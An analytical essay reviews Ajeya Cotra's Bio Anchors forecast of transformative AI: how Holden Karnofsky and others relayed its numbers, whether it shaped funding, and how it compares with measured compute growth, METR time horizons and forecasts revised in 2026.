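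Klein spent much of the episode on charity before turning to AI. When he asked why this century mattered so much, Karnofsky replied that the long-run future could be radically unfamiliar, that the right kind of AI could bring it about quickly, and that such AI would more likely than not arrive this century. Klein then pressed him on economic growth, raw materials, the slowness of drug trials and whether people should build such systems at all. He did not ask where the probability came from, and Bio Anchors did not come up in the discussion of AI. A New York Times podcast presumably reached far more people than a reading group, so the largest audience probably heard the vaguest version of the forecast. Klein had "a lot of trouble believing" some of the wilder predictions.

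Of the three interviewers, Patel challenged the method most directly. He wondered whether a guess by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov might have had fewer sources of error than a calculation with eight steps, several of them uncertain by orders of magnitude. He added that a missing ninth step might invalidate the whole calculation. Karnofsky answered that Bio Anchors was a very important input to his thinking but only one of several, and that he would not try to summarise it on a podcast. Instead, he reduced it to two observations: AI systems had never done as much computation per second as a human brain, and training one that did would probably become affordable this century.

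This reply makes the forecast harder to refute, because the two observations could be true even if Cotra's numbers were far off. It also gives up most of what made her report distinctive. In 2021 Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that the specific estimates of when PASTA would arrive rested mostly on the biological anchors framework. If so, people who heard only the two observations had little basis for choosing between 2040 and 2090.

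### How the numbers changed as people repeated them

Karnofsky himself used the figure of more than 10% for two different claims. In his post, "more than 10%" was the chance of transformative AI by 2036. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people could reasonably disagree with his probabilities, but he thought the evidence still left a chance of more than 10% "or something" that this was the most important century. The second claim covers about 80 years instead of 15. It is also stronger, since transformative AI could arrive without making this the most important century in history. Someone who only half-remembered the two claims could easily confuse them.

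Reynolds wrote in his 2023 notes that he expected humanity's intellectual superiority to largely fade by the end of the century. He said this forecast came mainly from Cotra's report, which he paraphrased as giving transformative AI about an 80% chance by 2100. He credited her chart to Cold Takes, so at least some of his material came through Karnofsky. He also gave Karnofsky's own figure of about two in three.

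Reynolds was a fairly careful reader. He attributed each estimate to the right person and warned that such forecasts were meant to bound expectations, not to be precise. But he did not mention that Cotra's 80% was about affordability, or that Karnofsky's number was lower partly because he discounted for the burden of proof. Without that explanation, the two figures look like separate opinions about the same event, when Karnofsky's is largely an adjustment of Cotra's.

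Reynolds's definition of transformative AI also differed slightly from Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy's definition, as CUEA quoted it, covers a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Reynolds wrote that the transition would be roughly comparable "but probably more significant". His wording makes the greater significance likely rather than just possible, so the same 80% applies to a larger event.

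Reynolds also added an inference of his own. Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in 2022, and he concluded "by induction" that she must also have raised her 80% probability for 2100. This is a plausible guess, but it does not follow, because a forecaster can move probability from the 2050s to the 2030s without changing the total for 2100. In Cotra's original model, that total could not exceed 90%, because she gave a 10% weight to none of the anchors being right. Her 2022 median was also a personal estimate, whereas the 80% was the model's output.

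Among the course documents, these notes come closest to showing that the report persuaded a reader, since Reynolds named it as the main source of a forecast he shared. But they are only one man's account, and he was not a typical reader. He had thousands of hours of training in machine learning and had chosen to take a course on AI safety, so he may have been inclined to accept the forecast before he saw it.

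### Whether the forecast moved money

Karnofsky himself made the strongest claim about influence. He told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. Cotra's 2020 forecast cannot have been the original reason, because the foundation had made AI risk a priority by 2016. Klein quoted a 2018 update in which the foundation expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for causes, including AI, chosen for their effect on the long-run future.

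The foundation commissioned its technical reports because it was already making the bet. Karnofsky said the reasoning had existed only in informal conversations, on whiteboards and in scattered Google Docs, where no sceptic could examine it properly. Relying on it "felt very unhealthy", he said. The reports could have led the foundation to change course but did not. Such a check is a real influence, though a much weaker one than causing the original decision.

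The numbers may have had more effect on Karnofsky himself. He said he had decided only in the past year that he wanted to spend all his professional time on the issue. When Wiblin asked what had changed his mind, Karnofsky said he had come to believe that AI experts were quiet about the subject because they had not thought about it, and that humanity already lived in a very strange period. His job had also changed, and he found it more convincing to start from a huge event that might well be coming than from the enormous value of future generations. He did not name Bio Anchors in this answer, but the last reason depends on the event being reasonably likely, and Cotra's report was his main quantitative evidence for that.

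He told 80,000 Hours that if better projections showed computing would keep getting cheaper for only ten more years and then stop, he would have "a lot less energy" for the cause but probably would not drop it. This is the best evidence that the calculation mattered to him, but it is an untested prediction about his own behaviour.

Patel asked Karnofsky what he would do differently if AI were more than five decades away. Karnofsky said he would be inclined to ignore AI that was 500 years off, but that if it were 10 to 80 years away, he would support people early in their careers who could spend their lives on the problem. On that reasoning, moving the median from 2050 to 2060 would change few grants. In her interview with Filan, Cotra had expected timing to matter more.

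In 2021 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the foundation had much more money for long-term causes than it could find good uses for, largely because so few people shared its view of the world. He wrote the series partly so that more people would share that view. If the summary affected grants, it probably did so by recruiting people who later applied for them, but a reading list cannot show how many of the students applied.

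The case that the summary affected government policy is even weaker. When Klein asked what listeners could do, Karnofsky recommended research on making AI systems behave as intended and finding more people who would take the situation seriously. He thought most other actions he could name might turn out very good or very bad, and he did not want his role to be stopping people from building powerful technologies.

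## The forecast against measured data and later forecasts

Nobody can check Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI until someone builds it, but Epoch AI has measured how fast developers' computation is growing. The key quantity is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective compares Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023. Alexander took the comparison from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which he attributes to John Crox. Spending on AI and the price of computation were close to the forecasts, so Cotra more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured rate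 was about 3.0. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

### What faster growth does to the date

GPT-3's training run took about 10²³ FLOP. The middle of Cotra's range is about 10¹² times higher. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
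|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6 | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3 | The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 | Epoch AI's measurements | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the 22 years, and correcting everything else removes only one more, which is why Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress.

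Growth of 3.6 times a year gives a date about ten years before the model's median, because Cotra expected growth to slow. Her projections for prices, spending and algorithms after 2025 together imply growth of about 2.4 times a year.

The real model is also more complex than a constant rate. It spreads probability over many possible requirements, caps spending, and limits how far algorithms can improve. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra allowed the requirement to fall only about a hundredfold by 2100, and progress at 3.0 times a year would reach that limit in just over four years.

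Davidson's model originally predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. When Crox recalculated it with Epoch AI's growth rates, the date moved only to late 2034. To reach 2030, he also cut the effective compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admitted that this percentage was hard to ground in data. Alexander attributes the 2030 result to Epoch AI's numbers and does not mention the lower compute requirement. His claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close is therefore too strong, at least for Davidson's version.

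### One study of image recognition

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, or 1.7 times less each year.

Cotra then lowered this rate to about 1.3. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, but not at a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

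Her adjustment explains only about a third of the shortfall, in proportional terms. Even with the paper's rate unchanged, she would have assumed 1.7, while Epoch AI measured 3.0. Alexander explains the rest by arguing that researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task like matching AlexNet, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research" into this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed how much could depend on one or two such guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also criticised the model for treating the pace of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as fixed values instead of ranges. Using ranges would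 probably have put more weight on early dates.

The measured rate is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models, all between about three and four times a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. It measures how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell, and it includes improvements made after the initial training. Matching a level of ability may be easier than reaching it first, since later developers can copy what worked. The higher figures are therefore a poor guide to the rate of progress at the frontier, but they make it unlikely that 3.0 is too high.

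### Did reasoning models change the paradigm?

Yudkowsky had expected some new method to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened. He accepts that progress sped up around 2024 when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more computation after training. But he considers the change too small to have caused much of the error in Cotra's model.

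A reply on LessWrong, the forum where Cotra had posted her draft, argued that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, much of the recent improvement came from something Cotra had not projected.

The timing fits, since according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from being rewarded for successful attempts. One commenter who disagreed with the reply estimated that the extra computation had produced roughly two years of progress at almost no cost, but said that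 it soon costs more than hiring people, so developers still depend on larger training runs.

The reply identifies a real gap in Bio Anchors, but it gives Yudkowsky too much credit. He had expected GPT-3's design to stall early, and reasoning models are still large language models with more training. Alexander credits him with the more modest argument that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people tired of waiting found something better. That argument has held up well, whichever side is right about reasoning models.

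The critic also attacked the anchors themselves. Alexander had defended them by pointing out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. The critic answered that if a method can produce absurd extremes, there is no reason to trust its middle. This seems a fair criticism of the method's reliability, even if the average turns out to be good. Another commenter recalled adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Her framework could therefore produce the dates many forecasters now favour, but only if the user already had better inputs.

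Cruder methods have sometimes done no worse than Cotra's. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their forecasts on the brain's operations per second and did not estimate training costs as she did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

### The checks Karnofsky proposed

Karnofsky's 2021 post suggested ways to tell whether the forecast was on track. The most useful check has been the pace of hardware and software progress. Hardware has improved roughly as Cotra projected and software has improved faster than she projected, so the date she forecast now looks too late.

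Forecasters have learned much less from comparing models with animals of similar "size". By Karnofsky's estimate, GPT-3 was smaller than a mouse's brain. It could write passable prose but could not have found its way around a room. Later models are even less like animals. Nobody can say whether a model is more or less capable than a mouse without a test that suits both.

Karnofsky also thought the forecast would be too early if some important tasks turned out to be unlearnable. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models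 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

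Models do less well when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a related doubt about ordinary work by comparing extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as a day of any researcher's work. It is weaker evidence that the models have hit a limit, since Kinniment and colleagues found that the models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

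Cotra's horizon length is the length of a training attempt, while METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can finish. Alexander makes a different mistake by confusing the two. He argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models are not yet transformative even though they can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes. But a model trained on short attempts may still be able to do long tasks, as in Karnofsky's essay example.

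The better test is whether developers have used as much effective compute as the anchor requires. Crox estimated that leading models had reached about 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2024, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. Relative to 2020 algorithms, the baseline Cotra used, that is about 10²⁸ FLOP, the median for the lifetime anchor. If growth continued at 10.7 times a year, developers would reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ around the end of 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. These dates are rough, and probably too early if GPT-5 is typical of recent training runs, but the short-horizon anchor has not been ruled out.

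### How forecasters revised their dates

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a model could be transformative with fewer abilities. She had assumed it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI research also seemed easier to learn through short training attempts. This part of the ten-year change did not come from faster AI progress.

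Readers found it odd that her new numbers included a 10% chance by 2026 but only five more percentage points over the four years to 2030. She agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high.

Davidson's model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, this brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, although *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045. Davidson was forecasting when AI could fully automate cognitive labour, and he kept the slow rate of algorithmic progress.

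In January 2026 Cotra guessed that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though the harder set of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

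A larger revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of it could be read in several ways.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, worked out what doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the gain in speed, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten times because the easiest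 ideas run out, and Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times. She wrote that a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Bio Anchors doesn't include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If she is right, its rate of algorithmic progress is wrong, and so is its assumption that the rate is steady.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration they now inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive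 model. They deserve credit for reporting this, but their forecast moved this far because of one heavily redacted report and could easily move again.

Other forecasters had shortened their timelines earlier in 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected larger training runs and better tools for managing long tasks. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post, gives his median date for research parity as early 2031, and gives early 2030 for Cotra. Research parity is the point at which losing all its human researchers would hurt a company less than going back to the AI of 2020. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel, who had doubted Karnofsky's multi-step calculation in 2023, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

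*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates, from a poll the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, assuming this happens this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

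| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive labour | Median 2043 or 2045 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI that could automate the whole economy | About 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Research parity | Median early 2031 |
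| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Median mid-2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Differences in definition explain some of this spread. Cotra has warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the expected wait. For example, a company could have an excellent AI researcher before any AI could do every office job well. But Greenblatt's median for a demanding milestone, AI better than top experts, is still about 18 years earlier than the institute's, so the forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress.

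Recent progress modestly supports the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Accuracy on these near-term forecasts may be a poor guide to who is right about 2050.

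In 2021, four years before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky struggled to understand anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. Cotra's 2022 estimate of 35% was well below that level. Greenblatt's forecast of AI better than top experts is above it, if such AI would count as transformative, and so are the AI Futures Project's forecasts.
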